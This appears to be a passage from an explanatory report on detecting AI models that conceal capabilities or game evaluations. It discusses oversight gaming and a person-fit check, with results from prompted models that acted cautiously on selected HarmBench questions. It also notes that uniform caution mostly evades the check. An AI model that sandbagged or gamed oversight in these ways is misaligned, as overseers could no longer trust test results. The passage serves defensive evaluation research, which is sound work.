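OpenAI's card for Astra makes a related distinction between "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Only oversight gaming makes a test result wrong. OpenAI counts both from the model's written reasoning, so it can miss cases that don't appear there.

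### The person-fit check

Another check needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals or reasoning. The item response model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to safety benchmarks gives the probability that a model of a given ability passes each question. A model that fails many easy questions and passes many hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Psychologists use this "person-fit" check to find cheating and careless answers in human exams.

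To test it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to make models behave unusually on 196 HarmBench questions. The prompts told a model that it was in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs this applied to every question, in some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and in others only to questions with a certain phrase. The researchers set the cut-off so that the check would flag 10% of 171 ordinary models:

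| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only on questions with the phrase | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

The check flagged at least 80% of the selective runs under each of the three wordings of the prompt. It did badly on uniform changes because a model that is more cautious everywhere has the same pattern of answers as one that is naturally cautious. A second check, which compares the model's ability with an earlier estimate, flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of every kind of run. But the earlier estimate has to come from a time when the model was behaving normally, and an evaluator won't have one for a new model.

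In the running example, the check's usefulness would depend on whether it flags 90% or 35% of concealing models. Suppose it worked equally well on capability tests, and the evaluator applied it after two negatives. If it flagged 90% of concealing models and 10% of the rest, a model without a flag would have a 2.5% probability of danger, and the developer could use standard safeguards. If it flagged 35% of concealing models, that probability would be 12.8%. The developer would then use extra safeguards with or without a flag, so the check would have no value. The concealing models in the example show no sign of the capability on any question, so 35% is the closer match.

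Even the higher figure is uncertain. Each combination of wording and scope had only 10 or 11 runs, and 8 flags in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The models were also following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether the check would detect a model trained to evade it. They add that questions chosen on today's models may not stay informative for future ones. A flag also doesn't prove concealment. If one run in 20 involves selective behaviour and the check catches 90% of those, about two thirds of the flagged runs will be ordinary, so a flag is better used as a reason to run a different kind of test than as a verdict.
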